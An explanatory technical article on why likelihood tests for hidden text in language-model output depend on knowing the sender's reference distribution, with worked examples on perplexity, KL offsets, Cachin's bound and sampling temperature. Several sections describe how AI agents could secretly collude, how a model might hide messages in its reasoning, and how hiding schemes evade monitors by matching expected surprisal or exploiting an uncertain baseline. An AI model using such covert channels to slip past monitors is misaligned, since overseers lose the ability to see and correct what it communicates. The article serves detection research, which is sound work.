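# The reference-distribution problem in likelihood-based detection of hidden text

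## How does a likelihood test look for hidden text?

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, so that an onlooker doesn't suspect a secret exchange. Encryption scrambles a message but leaves the exchange visible. Steganalysis tries to detect hidden messages, usually without decoding them. People used to hide messages in letters, telegrams, images and sound recordings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, let plain text hold much more hidden information, because they choose each word partly at random and a hider can use those choices to encode a message.

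In a likelihood test, the tester calculates how probable a text would have been if the sender were hiding nothing, and flags it if it is too improbable, or improbable in the wrong places. The probabilities with which such a sender would produce each text make up the sender's reference distribution, or baseline. Text drawn from that distribution is called cover text, and text that carries a hidden message is called stego text. The arithmetic is easy, but the baseline is hard to obtain because, for a language model, it depends on the model's weights, settings and inputs, and the tester may never have seen any of them.

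### How a language model picks its words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities when high and sharpens them when low. In *Large Language Models*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) calculate next-word probabilities for "So long and thanks for" with the vocabulary reduced to four words. At a temperature of 1, "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

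The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Many deployments trim the list of candidate tokens before drawing. Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p truncation keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The sampling settings are the temperature and the truncation.

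A token's context is everything the model read before it. This includes the system prompt, the user's messages, the results of any tools the model has called, and the model's own earlier text. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software silently places before the user's words. It can be long, and Jurafsky and Martin put the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words. Someone who intercepts only a reply doesn't see the system prompt.

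### Scoring a text in bits

The surprisal of a token, measured in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Suppose a travel assistant looks up a timetable, finds a 12:00 departure, and replies, "The train leaves at noon". The table shows the surprisal of that reply with the question and timetable in the context, and again with no context. The probabilities are invented to keep the numbers round.

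| Token | Probability, full context | Surprisal (bits) | Probability, no context | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/4 | 2 | 1/8 | 3 |
| train | 1/2 | 1 | 1/1024 | 10 |
| leaves | 1/2 | 1 | 1/16 | 4 |
| at | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| noon | 1/2 | 1 | 1/64 | 6 |
| Average | | 1.2 | | 5 |

Perplexity is two raised to the average surprisal. With the full context, it is about 2.3, which is equivalent to a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Without the context, the perplexity of the same words under the same model is 32.

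A surprisal figure means little until the tester knows how much surprisal to expect. That expected amount is the entropy: the average surprisal of a source's text under the source's own probabilities. For the four words after "So long and thanks for" it is

$$H(P) = -\sum_x P(x)\log_2 P(x) \approx 1.75 \text{ bits.}$$

Now suppose a tester scores the same source with a different distribution, $Q$, that gives each of the four words a probability of 1/4. Every word then has a surprisal of 2 bits, so the average is also 2 bits. The average surprisal of one source's text under another source's probabilities is called the cross-entropy. Here it is about 0.25 bits higher than the average under the true distribution. This difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra surprisal per token from scoring text with the wrong distribution.

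$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The penalty is zero only when the two distributions agree, and swapping them can change its size. If the source chose evenly and the tester scored its choices with $P$, the penalty would be 0.29 bits.

The simplest likelihood test uses perplexity alone. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in which a reference model trained on harmless traffic scores each message and the operator investigates those with unusually high perplexity. The paper also notes that a hider can keep perplexity at a natural level. In the four-word example, a source that wrote "all" 63.5% of the time and "your" the rest would average 1.75 bits, the same as the honest source, but would never write "the" or "that". An honest source would produce neither word in ten draws only about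 one time in 200. A tester who has the whole baseline can therefore detect the difference, but a tester who has only the expected average will miss it. Text can also be suspicious because it is too predictable, not only because it is too strange.

### The prisoners and the warden

The theory behind these tests grew out of a thought experiment that the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons described in 1983. Two accomplices are held in widely separated prison cells and can communicate only through messages carried by the warden's agents. The warden allows this partly because he hopes to fool the prisoners with forgeries, but he insists on being able to read everything. The prisoners want to plan an escape, so they need to hide a second channel inside innocent-looking messages, even though the warden has every reason to suspect them.

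Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's problem into a hypothesis test. The warden is passive, meaning he reads messages but doesn't alter them. Cover texts follow a distribution $P$ and stego texts follow a distribution $S$, and the warden must decide which distribution produced a given text. If he knew both, his best statistic would be the ratio of the text's probability under $S$ to its probability under $P$. In practice a tester seldom knows $S$, because it depends on a scheme the hiders keep secret, and must instead measure how badly the text fits $P$.

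The warden can go wrong in two ways. His false-positive rate, $\alpha$, is the share of innocent texts that he flags, and his miss rate, $\beta$, is the share of stego texts that he lets through. Cachin's model limits how small the pair can be:

$$\alpha\log_2\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\log_2\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(P\|S)$$

The left side is also a KL divergence, between the distributions of the warden's yes-or-no verdicts on cover texts and on stego texts. Reducing a text to a verdict discards information, so the divergence between the verdicts can't exceed the divergence between the texts. This limit applies to any detector that uses only the text, whatever its method or computing power.

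The divergence here is for the whole text, so it accumulates as the text gets longer. Suppose a hiding scheme adds 0.01 bits of divergence per token and the warden will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. Over 10 tokens the total is 0.1 bits, and the bound means he can catch at most about 10% of stego texts. The limit rises to 53% over 100 tokens and 99.9% over 1,000, where it barely constrains him. A real test may fall well short of these limits. If the divergence is exactly zero, the warden flags stego texts at the same rate as innocent ones, however long the text is and whatever test he uses.

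Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. AUC is the chance that the test scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing tests, but it averages over false-positive rates too high for any operator to accept. A service that tests a million innocent replies a day at a 1% false-positive rate will have 10,000 false alarms a day to investigate. It needs a test that detects hidden text at a false-positive rate of one in a thousand or one in a million, and a test with a respectable AUC can catch very little at those rates.

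### Which "normal"?

Cachin's warden knows $P$, the distribution of innocent text. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk et al., 2024) explicitly states, in its review of this branch of the theory, that all parties are assumed to know this distribution. For text from a language model, though, the innocent distribution could be at least three things: how people write, how a given model writes on average across everything people ask of it, or what this particular deployment would write in this context, with these weights and sampling settings.

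The timetable reply can pass one of these standards and fail another. "The train leaves at noon" is unremarkable as human writing. To a tester who knows the model but has no context, it is fairly surprising, mostly because nothing before it mentions a train. In the deployment, where the model had just read a 12:00 departure, it is close to the most predictable reply. If the timetable instead says 14:05, the sentence still looks fine to a human reader and gets the same score from the tester without context. Given the timetable, however, "noon" might now have a probability of 1/4096 and a surprisal of 12 bits. Only a tester with the timetable can see this spike, and even that tester can't tell from surprisal alone whether "noon" is a code word or a mistake, because surprisal measures only how unusual a token is.

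Average perplexity varies too much between real corpora for a fixed threshold to work. *Towards Next-Generation Steganalysis* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared human-written and stego sentences from three domains. Innocent tweets had an average perplexity of about 946, against about 254 for both film and news text. All three hiding methods tested on news produced text with a lower average perplexity than the human original, and one averaged 110. A detector that flagged text with a perplexity above 300 would flag the average innocent tweet and miss the average news sentence containing a message.

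Someone hiding text must also consider which reference distribution to match. Some schemes leave a language model's token probabilities unchanged, so a test that uses the model as its reference has nothing to detect. *FreStega* (Pang, 2024) tested schemes of this type on several open models and compared the results with real comments from the film site IMDB. The stego texts had zero or near-zero divergence from the models, but their word frequencies differed from those of the comments, and classifiers trained on the two sets could tell them apart. Language models overuse common words and underuse rare ones, so text that matches a model exactly does the same.

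A defender could use a classifier that separates such texts from human comments, but it detects machine writing and would presumably flag a harmless bot just as readily. The right baseline depends on who the innocent senders are. On a film site they are mostly people, but on a company's chatbot server the only one is the deployed model, so the $P$ in Cachin's bound is that model's distribution in that context. A tester who substitutes human writing or some general-purpose model computes the divergence from a different distribution, and the bound no longer applies to the test.

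### Two senders

Even on the chatbot server, it matters who hides the text. One possibility is a compromised server, where the model computes its probabilities as usual but an intruder controls the software that chooses tokens from them and alters its choices. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, list what could leak this way: the model's weights, private prompts, or any other data the intruder wants. The operator can monitor and limit the output tokens but can't shut them off, since a server that returns no text is useless.

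The baseline in this case is at least well defined, since the operator owns the model and the baseline is what that model would have produced on an uncompromised server. Rinberg and colleagues build their defence on this. They reason that because generation follows a known procedure, smuggling data into the output has to disturb that procedure somewhere.

Alternatively, the server may be sound and the sampling correct, but the model itself hides text because training has shaped its weights to do so. A trusted copy of the model, given the same context, would assign the stego text the same probabilities as the original did, because it has the same weights. Rinberg and colleagues say in a footnote that their scheme offers no protection when leaking is the model's intended behaviour.

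To find this sender, the tester needs to know how the model would write if it were not hiding anything, and a copy of the weights does not directly show that. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) doubt that anyone can obtain such a baseline for a model's written-out reasoning. They reproduce a strangely worded passage of reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model, and nobody can say whether the wording is a harmless quirk of training or an attempt at a code. They argue that odd wording is poor evidence of hidden content, because innocent text can be odd and hidden content can look ordinary. What counts as ordinary reasoning also varies between models.

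### Messages between agents

Much of the current interest in these tests is due to AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system built on a language model that takes in its surroundings, keeps state between turns, carries out plans, and acts through tools or messages to other agents. An overseer would naturally look for trouble in those messages, which are also the text that carries any hidden content.

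Agents could learn to hide text in their messages without anyone intending it. Motwani and colleagues argue that this could happen if agents reach their main goal more easily by colluding but lose points when an overseer catches them. Secret collusion then scores higher than open collusion or honest work, so training that rewards the score will favour it. Their argument requires a badly specified objective, but not a wish to deceive. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that current models can hide private messages in ordinary-looking replies when instructed to, with uneven success.

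Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built 50 small markets to test what an overseer would notice. Sellers sent one another remarks about trading, and in 20 of the markets two sellers shared a code in which the first letter of a message told the partner whether to hold or lower its price. A monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets, so it raised no false alarms but also caught nothing. Another monitor, which read every seller's messages, flagged nine of the ten markets with no collusion, a false-positive rate of 90%. Evaluating a monitor therefore requires both its false-positive rate and its miss rate.

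In the market experiment, one experimenter could see every prompt, but real agents will often belong to different organisations. In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) formulates Cachin's test for that setting, comparing the cover distribution with the stego distribution at a fixed false-positive rate of 1% or 0.1%. His example is a procurement platform where suppliers' agents submit bids and a few of them use phrasing or timing to agree on the winner in advance. The platform's operator can read the bids and log when they arrived, but cannot see the agents' weights or private prompts, so it cannot compute how any of those agents would have written an honest bid.

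## What goes wrong when the reference distribution is wrong?

The operator of that procurement platform could still run a likelihood test, but only by assuming a reference distribution $Q$ in place of the agents' true innocent distribution $P$. If $Q$ differs from $P$, the test can flag innocent suppliers and miss guilty ones, and collecting more text won't correct the mistake.

### The offset

When text follows $P$ and the tester scores it with $Q$, the expected surprisal per token is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

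$$-\sum_x P(x)\log_2 Q(x) = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

A tester who believes in $Q$ expects $H(Q)$ instead. Innocent text therefore misses the tester's expectation by an offset of

$$\Delta = H(P) - H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)$$

This formula has no term for a hidden message or for the length of the text. The KL term is never negative, so it can only make innocent text look more surprising. The entropy difference is positive if the sender's normal text is more varied than the tester assumes, perhaps because the temperature is higher, and negative if that text is more predictable.

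Suppose a sender chooses among four tokens and draws each one independently.

| Token | Assumed probability ($Q$) | Surprisal under $Q$ (bits) | True innocent probability ($P$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.125 | 3 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.125 | 3 | 0.15 |

The tester expects an average of 1.75 bits, the entropy of $Q$, but innocent text averages 1.90 bits. About 0.12 bits of the 0.15-bit offset come from the difference in entropy and 0.03 from the KL divergence.

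A difference of 0.15 bits would be hard to notice in a short text, because the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of about 0.83 bits. Averaging over $N$ tokens divides that standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose the tester flags a text when its average surprisal is more than 1.645 of these smaller standard deviations above 1.75 bits. This threshold would flag 5% of innocent texts if $Q$ were correct. The next table uses the normal approximation to give the share of innocent texts that the test actually flags.

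| Length (tokens) | Alarm threshold (bits per token) | Innocent texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.02 | 23% |
| 100 | 1.89 | 57% |
| 400 | 1.82 | 98% |

The threshold moves towards 1.75 as the text gets longer, while innocent text stays at 1.90. They cross at about 83 tokens, and beyond that point the test flags most innocent texts. With an offset a tenth as large, they cross at a hundred times the length, about 8,300 tokens. That is long for a single reply, but a tester who pools a sender's messages to look for a faint signal could easily reach it.

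Setting a stricter false-alarm target doesn't help much. At 400 tokens, a tester aiming for one false alarm in a thousand innocent texts would flag 70% of innocent texts, and a tester aiming for one in a million would still flag 13%.

### Why longer texts give false confidence

The example draws tokens independently, but a language model conditions each token on everything before it. Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, proved that average surprisal settles down in this case too. They work with log-perplexity, the same average in natural-log units called nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At each position $n$, let $P_n$ be the source's next-token distribution and $Q_n$ the scoring model's, both given the text so far. The average cross-entropy along the text is

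$$h_N(P,Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{y} P_n(y)\ln Q_n(y)$$

Their theorem limits how often the log-perplexity $\ell_N$ strays from this value by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\big(|\ell_N - h_N(P,Q)| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\left[-\frac{Nt}{2cL}\min\left(1,\frac{t}{cL}\right)\right], \qquad c = \frac{4\sqrt2}{\ln 2} \approx 8.16$$

If the source and the scoring model are the same, the theorem needs no condition beyond a finite vocabulary, and $L$ is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. If they differ, each model must also give every token a probability of either zero or at least some floor $\varepsilon$, and $L = \ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

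The proof compares each token's surprisal with its expected value given the preceding text. The difference averages zero whatever came before, so the differences tend to cancel even though the tokens depend on one another. A few enormous surprisals could prevent this. They are rare when the source and the scoring model agree, because a token with a tiny probability seldom appears. But if the source differs from the scoring model, it may often write tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability, so the theorem needs the floor on the model's probabilities to limit how large the surprisals can be.

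The theorem excludes texts containing a token to which the scoring model gives zero probability. Radvand and colleagues treat those texts as settled, since that model cannot have written them. This is correct only if the tester has the right model and settings. If $Q$ wrongly excludes a token that the innocent sender can write, a single use of that token makes the surprisal infinite, and the tester concludes with certainty that the sender is guilty.

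Radvand and colleagues designed their test to find out whether a particular model wrote a text, so a close match is their positive result. A tester looking for hidden text instead assumes that innocent text comes from the sender's normal model, and treats a mismatch as a sign of tampering. The same theorem applies to both tests. An innocent text's average surprisal approaches the entropy the tester predicted if the reference is right. If the reference is wrong, the average approaches the cross-entropy just as reliably, and any persistent gap between the cross-entropy and the predicted entropy looks like strong evidence of tampering.

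The inequality is too loose to set thresholds for ordinary messages. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance $t$ of 0.1 nats, it doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5% until the text is several million tokens long. Radvand and colleagues report good results on texts of practical length, so convergence is evidently much faster in practice. Their inequality does give the right scaling for small tolerances, where halving $t$ requires four times as much text.

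### A wrong reference can also hide a message

Now suppose that innocent text is more predictable than the tester assumes, with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Its average score under the same $Q$ is 1.60 bits, so the offset is −0.15. The alarm almost never goes off for innocent text, and the tester may conclude from this that the test works well.

Suppose also that a hiding scheme makes the sender's choices more even, giving stego text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. These match $Q$, so stego text averages the 1.75 bits per token that the tester expects from an innocent sender, and the test flags only 5% of it at any length. A tester using the true innocent distribution, with the same 5% false-positive rate, would catch about 62% of stego texts at 100 tokens and 99% at 400.

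The problem doesn't depend on the exact match with $Q$, which only simplifies the arithmetic. Any scheme that keeps average surprisal below 1.75 bits will evade this test even more easily.

A hider may also make text too predictable, so the tester could look for unusually low surprisal as well as high. But a two-sided 5% test would flag about 96% of innocent 400-token texts. The negative offset would then cause false alarms instead of concealing messages.

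The two terms in the offset can also cancel. If the innocent probabilities are 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, the average surprisal under $Q$ is 1.75 bits, exactly as predicted, even though $Q$ gives every token the wrong probability. A surprisal test would then have roughly the false-positive rate its user intended, but the matching average is little evidence that $Q$ would pass a more detailed test.

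### What each test needs

A perplexity threshold needs the fewest inputs, only a scoring model and a value for normal surprisal. That value can be the model's predicted entropy, as in the examples above, or an average from past messages, which would correct for a constant offset. Either way, the tester has to use one threshold for every message, however predictable its subject.

Subtracting predicted entropy corrects for some of that variation. In an example from Radvand and colleagues, a model gives "rises" a probability of 0.88 after "The sun also", because of the Hemingway title. After "The sun is", it spreads its probability over "shining", "bright", "hot" and other words. If all unlisted tokens are treated as one token, the predicted entropy is about 0.76 bits after the first phrase and 1.79 bits after the second. Their test computes the predicted entropy at every position and compares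 the average with the surprisal of the tokens that actually appeared, so a passage doesn't look suspicious merely because it is open-ended.

To do this, the tester needs the scoring model's whole next-token distribution at each position, or a good estimate of it. Radvand and colleagues show that repeated sampling can replace direct access to the probabilities. With 1,000 samples per position, performance was nearly as good as with exact probabilities in most of their settings. But samples drawn with the wrong prompt or sampling settings would only give a precise estimate of the wrong distribution. The entropy correction doesn't remove the offset either, because the tester computes the correction from $Q$.

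The guarantee also requires the alternative source's average cross-entropy to differ from the scoring model's predicted entropy by some minimum amount. A sufficient condition is roughly that the alternative's KL divergence from the scoring model exceeds the model's own entropy. Human writing or text from a very different model might meet this condition, but a hiding scheme that stays close to the sender's usual probabilities would not, since its divergence may be a small fraction of a bit per token.

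A likelihood ratio, the warden's best statistic when he knows both distributions, compares a text's probability under the stego distribution $S$ with its probability under the innocent one. If the tester uses $Q$ for the innocent distribution, an innocent token on average shifts the evidence towards $S$ by

$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{S(x)}{Q(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|S)$$

If this is positive, the test classifies innocent text as stego text, and longer texts strengthen the wrong conclusion. This happens when the assumed reference $Q$ is further from the true distribution, in KL divergence, than the stego distribution is. A small error in $Q$ that doesn't matter for a crude hiding scheme can therefore make the test fail for a subtle one, whose stego distribution is closer to the true distribution.

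In the first example, the innocent probabilities were 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. If the scheme changes them to 0.36, 0.30, 0.17 and 0.17, the stego distribution $S$ is only 0.007 bits from the true distribution $P$, while $Q$ is 0.029 bits away. A typical innocent text of 1,000 tokens would then be more than five million times as probable under $S$ as under $Q$. With the correct $P$ in place of $Q$, the same text would give odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of innocence.

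Knowing the hiding scheme isn't enough to fix this test. The scheme alters the sender's own probabilities, so a tester who doesn't know $P$ can't work out $S$ exactly either.

Rank tests measure where the sender's choices fall among the choices the reference would have made. For example, a tester can draw many replies from the reference model to the same prompt, score them, and find where the suspect reply ranks. If the sender's distribution matches the reference, the ranks should be spread evenly over many prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses this idea to check whether a provider has secretly swapped one model for another. The paper lists two limitations that also apply here. The tester must run an authentic copy of the reference model, which in practice restricts the method to models with published weights, and the paper did not test the method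 against an opponent who knows how the audit works.

Such tests use the whole distribution instead of one average, so they can detect a scheme that preserves average surprisal. They are also sensitive to more errors in the reference. In the example where the two parts of the offset cancelled, $Q$ predicts that token B will appear 100 times in 400 tokens, but an innocent sender writes it about 60 times, more than four standard deviations below the prediction. A test of token frequencies would therefore reject an innocent text that the surprisal test would accept.

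| Test | What the tester needs | Effect of a wrong reference on innocent text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | A scoring model and a normal level of surprisal | The average moves by $\Delta$ if the normal level comes from $Q$ |
| Surprisal minus predicted entropy | The next-token distribution at each position | The average moves by $\Delta$, calculated along the text |
| Likelihood ratio | The innocent and stego distributions | Points to a message if $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q) > \mathrm{KL}(P\|S)$ |
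| Rank or uniformity test | An authentic copy of the sender's model, or many samples from it, in the same context | Ranks become uneven, sometimes even when average surprisal is right |

Other training-free methods try to correct for how predictable a passage is. Radvand and colleagues describe two, DetectGPT and Binoculars. DetectGPT compares a passage's probability with that of lightly reworded versions, and Binoculars compares its perplexity under two related models. These detectors were developed to separate machine writing from human writing. A likelihood test on a chatbot must distinguish the model's ordinary output from a slightly altered version of it, which is harder.

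Hiding a message can alter the sampling distribution very slightly. In *Optimal Single-History Tokenization Disambiguation for Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography*, Jiang (2026) measured schemes that restrict a model's token choices so that the receiver can read the message reliably. On English text, one such scheme diverged from ordinary sampling by 0.0035 nats per token, and another by 0.102. At the lower rate, the divergence over 1,000 tokens is about 5 bits. By the same reasoning as Cachin's bound, a tester with an exact reference could catch at most about 85% of such texts while flagging 1% of innocent ones.

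Harmless differences between models can be much larger than that. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on the same material with the same settings but different random seeds. The KL divergence between them averaged 0.057 over eight reference prompts and ranged from 0.030 to 0.103. The average between the original model and a further-trained copy was 0.862.

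The KL figure of 0.057 is more than ten times the divergence of Jiang's subtler scheme, whether the unit is bits or nats, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models. A tester who used one of the GPT-2 copies as the reference for the other would have a baseline error far bigger than the signal. The total offset could be larger or smaller than the KL figure, depending on how the entropies differ. The spread across prompts suggests that subtracting a single constant wouldn't correct it.

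### Allowing for an uncertain baseline

A tester who doesn't know $P$ exactly might assume only that it belongs to some set of possible distributions. Statisticians call this a composite null hypothesis. The test must then keep its false-positive rate low for every distribution in the set, including the one that makes innocent text look most suspicious.

Detection needs only modestly more text if the set is a short list of known candidates, such as a dozen models that a supplier might be running. The attribution test of Radvand and colleagues compares a text's average surprisal under each model in two lists and picks the list containing the best match. Their bound on the chance of error grows in proportion to the number of candidates but falls exponentially with text length, so a list a thousand times longer requires only a fixed number of extra tokens for the same guarantee. The guarantee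 holds only if the true source is on one of the lists and models on opposite lists differ by a minimum KL divergence.

The tester can lose far more detection power when the possible baselines form a continuous range. In the four-token example, suppose the tester knows only that innocent text averages somewhere between 1.75 and 1.90 bits under $Q$. To protect senders at the upper end from false alarms, the tester must set the threshold above 1.90. If a sender's innocent text averages 1.75 bits, a scheme that adds 0.10 bits per token raises the average only to 1.85. Assuming that stego text varies about as much as innocent text, a tester who knew the exact baseline would catch 78% of this sender's stego messages at 400 tokens. The cautious tester catches about 0.2%, and that share approaches zero as texts get longer.

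A scheme that adds 0.25 bits per token falls outside the range, so the cautious tester can find it with enough text. At 100 tokens the detection rate drops from 91% to 33%, and at 400 tokens it recovers to 78%. More text makes up for the uncertainty only because the signal is larger than the uncertainty.

Statistics that use more than the average surprisal can reduce this problem. They can't help if the stego distribution is itself one that an innocent sender might follow, because then no test can flag stego text more often than it is allowed to flag innocent text. The earlier example of a missed message becomes such a case if the tester thinks an innocent sender might follow either $Q$ or the sharper distribution, since stego text from the sharper sender is indistinguishable from innocent text that follows $Q$.

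Hiders may be able to exploit the uncertain range. Ghanem argues that colluding agents can make their behaviour less detectable only by sending less hidden information. If so, a wider range lets them send more before they stand out. This trade-off is plausible for agents that signal through odd phrasing or timing, but it doesn't apply to schemes that leave the sender's token probabilities unchanged, which can carry a lot of information with no divergence.

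### When the correct reference doesn't help

If a hiding scheme produces text with $S = P$, the divergence in Cachin's bound is zero, and even a tester who knows $P$ exactly can do no better than chance. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) follows Cachin in calling a scheme $\varepsilon$-secure if that divergence is at most $\varepsilon$, and perfectly secure if it is zero. Researchers often call schemes designed to reach this standard "provably secure".

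This limit differs from the reference-distribution problem, although a likelihood test fails in both cases. A reference is wrong because the tester lacks information, such as the sender's weights or prompt, and obtaining that information can correct it. Perfect security is a property of the text, so the test fails even if the tester knows $P$ exactly. Anwar and colleagues list an unknown cover distribution and a perfectly secure scheme as separate reasons why classical detection fails, and they propose examining what the recipient does with the message. An operator who has recorded the random seed may also be able to detect hidden text by checking the individual draws instead of the distribution they came from.

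A scheme that is perfectly secure in theory may not be when it runs on a computer. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2023) measured divergence at about the level of numerical rounding error for their own scheme, and many orders of magnitude larger for three earlier schemes, arithmetic coding, Meteor and ADG. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, Yan and Murawaki (2026) also found that ADG doesn't strictly preserve the model's probabilities, and that the basic version of their own method distorted the distribution and reused randomness before they revised it.

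Rounding can make hidden text detectable. The hiding software stores probabilities with limited precision, so the smallest can round down to zero, and those tokens disappear from its output. An innocent sender will occasionally write one, because a language model gives small probabilities to a huge number of tokens. Jiang reports that *Breaking the "Provable Security"* (Cao, Wang and Hu, 2026) uses this effect, which it calls low-probability vanishing, to detect text from arithmetic coding and Meteor.

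Suppose, for illustration, that the vanished tokens together had a probability of 0.001 at each step. An innocent text of 1,000 tokens would have a 37% chance of containing none of them, so their absence would be weak evidence of hidden text. At 4,600 tokens, the chance falls to 1%. A tester who flagged every text of that length that contained none of them would catch all the stego text, with a 1% false-positive rate.

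The KL divergence for this trace can be tiny or infinite, depending on the direction of the comparison. From stego text to innocent text, it is about 0.0014 bits per token in this example. In the other direction it is infinite, because an innocent sender sometimes writes tokens that the hiding software never would. So a tiny reported divergence doesn't show that a scheme leaves no usable trace unless the paper also states the direction.

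Jiang regards the rounding problem as a flaw in the component that turns message bits into token choices, and one that a more carefully designed component could fix. He also notes that his analysis leaves out text length as a possible clue. All the schemes he compared stop generating text once the message is complete, so their outputs might differ in length from ordinary replies.

The test for vanished tokens also needs an accurate reference, especially for the least likely tokens. Many innocent deployments use top-k or top-p truncation, which removes those tokens. If the tester wrongly assumes that a sender uses no truncation, the test will flag every sufficiently long innocent text from that sender, because the expected rare tokens will be missing.

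## How much do temperature and other sampling settings shift the baseline?

Sampling settings are the easiest part of the baseline to change. A developer can raise the temperature by editing one number, and that may move text with no hidden message further from the distribution the tester expects than a subtle hiding scheme would.

### Temperature

Dividing every logit by $T$ has the same effect as raising the model's ordinary probabilities, those at $T = 1$, to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to one:

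$$p_i(T) = \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_i = \frac{p_i(1)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j(1)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose four tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$, each probability is raised to the power $1/T = 2$, giving weights of 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/64. Dividing by their sum, 22/64, gives new probabilities of 16/22, 4/22, 1/22 and 1/22. The last column of the table shows what a tester finds when scoring the resulting text at $T = 1$.

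| Sender's temperature | A | B | C | D | Average surprisal scored at $T = 1$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.727 | 0.182 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.413 | 0.260 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 1.91 |

The tester expects an average of 1.75 bits per token. A sender at temperature 1.5 exceeds that without hiding anything, and a test designed for 5% false alarms would flag 63% of that sender's innocent texts at 100 tokens and 99% at 400. A sender at temperature 0.5 almost never triggers the alarm, and a hiding scheme could add 0.39 bits per token before that sender's average reached 1.75.

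In real models, the size of the shift depends on the model and its other settings. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) generated replies to 2,000 chat prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, at a temperature of 1 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 50. The replies averaged 0.50 nats per token. Raising the temperature to 1.1 increased the average to 0.62, and tightening top-p to 0.85 reduced it to 0.37. If tokens were independent, a 0.1 error in temperature alone would make a 5% test flag most innocent texts longer than about 160 tokens. The same temperature change shifted the average by only about 0.02 nats in two Qwen models from Alibaba.

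*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) reports far larger shifts. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B generated a text for each of 2,000 prompts under 37 sampling settings. Average perplexity was 2.64 at a temperature of 0.5, 38 at 1 and 612 at 1.1. These averages don't change smoothly (top-k 50 gives 16 and top-k 75 gives 9.6), so a few extreme texts probably inflate some of them. The shifts are probably larger than in the Llama 3.1 result mainly because Karvonen and colleagues kept truncation on while they varied the temperature. Raising the temperature increases the probability of the least likely tokens by the largest factor, and truncation removes those tokens. Without truncation, an odd token can enter the context and lead to even odder ones.

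Dubois and colleagues also ran Binoculars, the two-model detector of machine writing. Its AUC was 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.02 at 1.1. An AUC of 0.02 means the detector ranked nearly every pair of texts the wrong way round, so a second threshold for unusually high scores would recover the signal. Another detector, Fast-DetectGPT, had an AUC of 0.44, close to chance, when the sender used a mild repetition penalty.

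An attempted repair for both detectors averaged the next-token distributions of all 37 settings into one reference. For Binoculars at 1.1, this raised the AUC from 0.02 to 0.03. A tester who is unsure of the settings can't fix the problem this way, because the average is still a single fixed baseline and no sender uses it.

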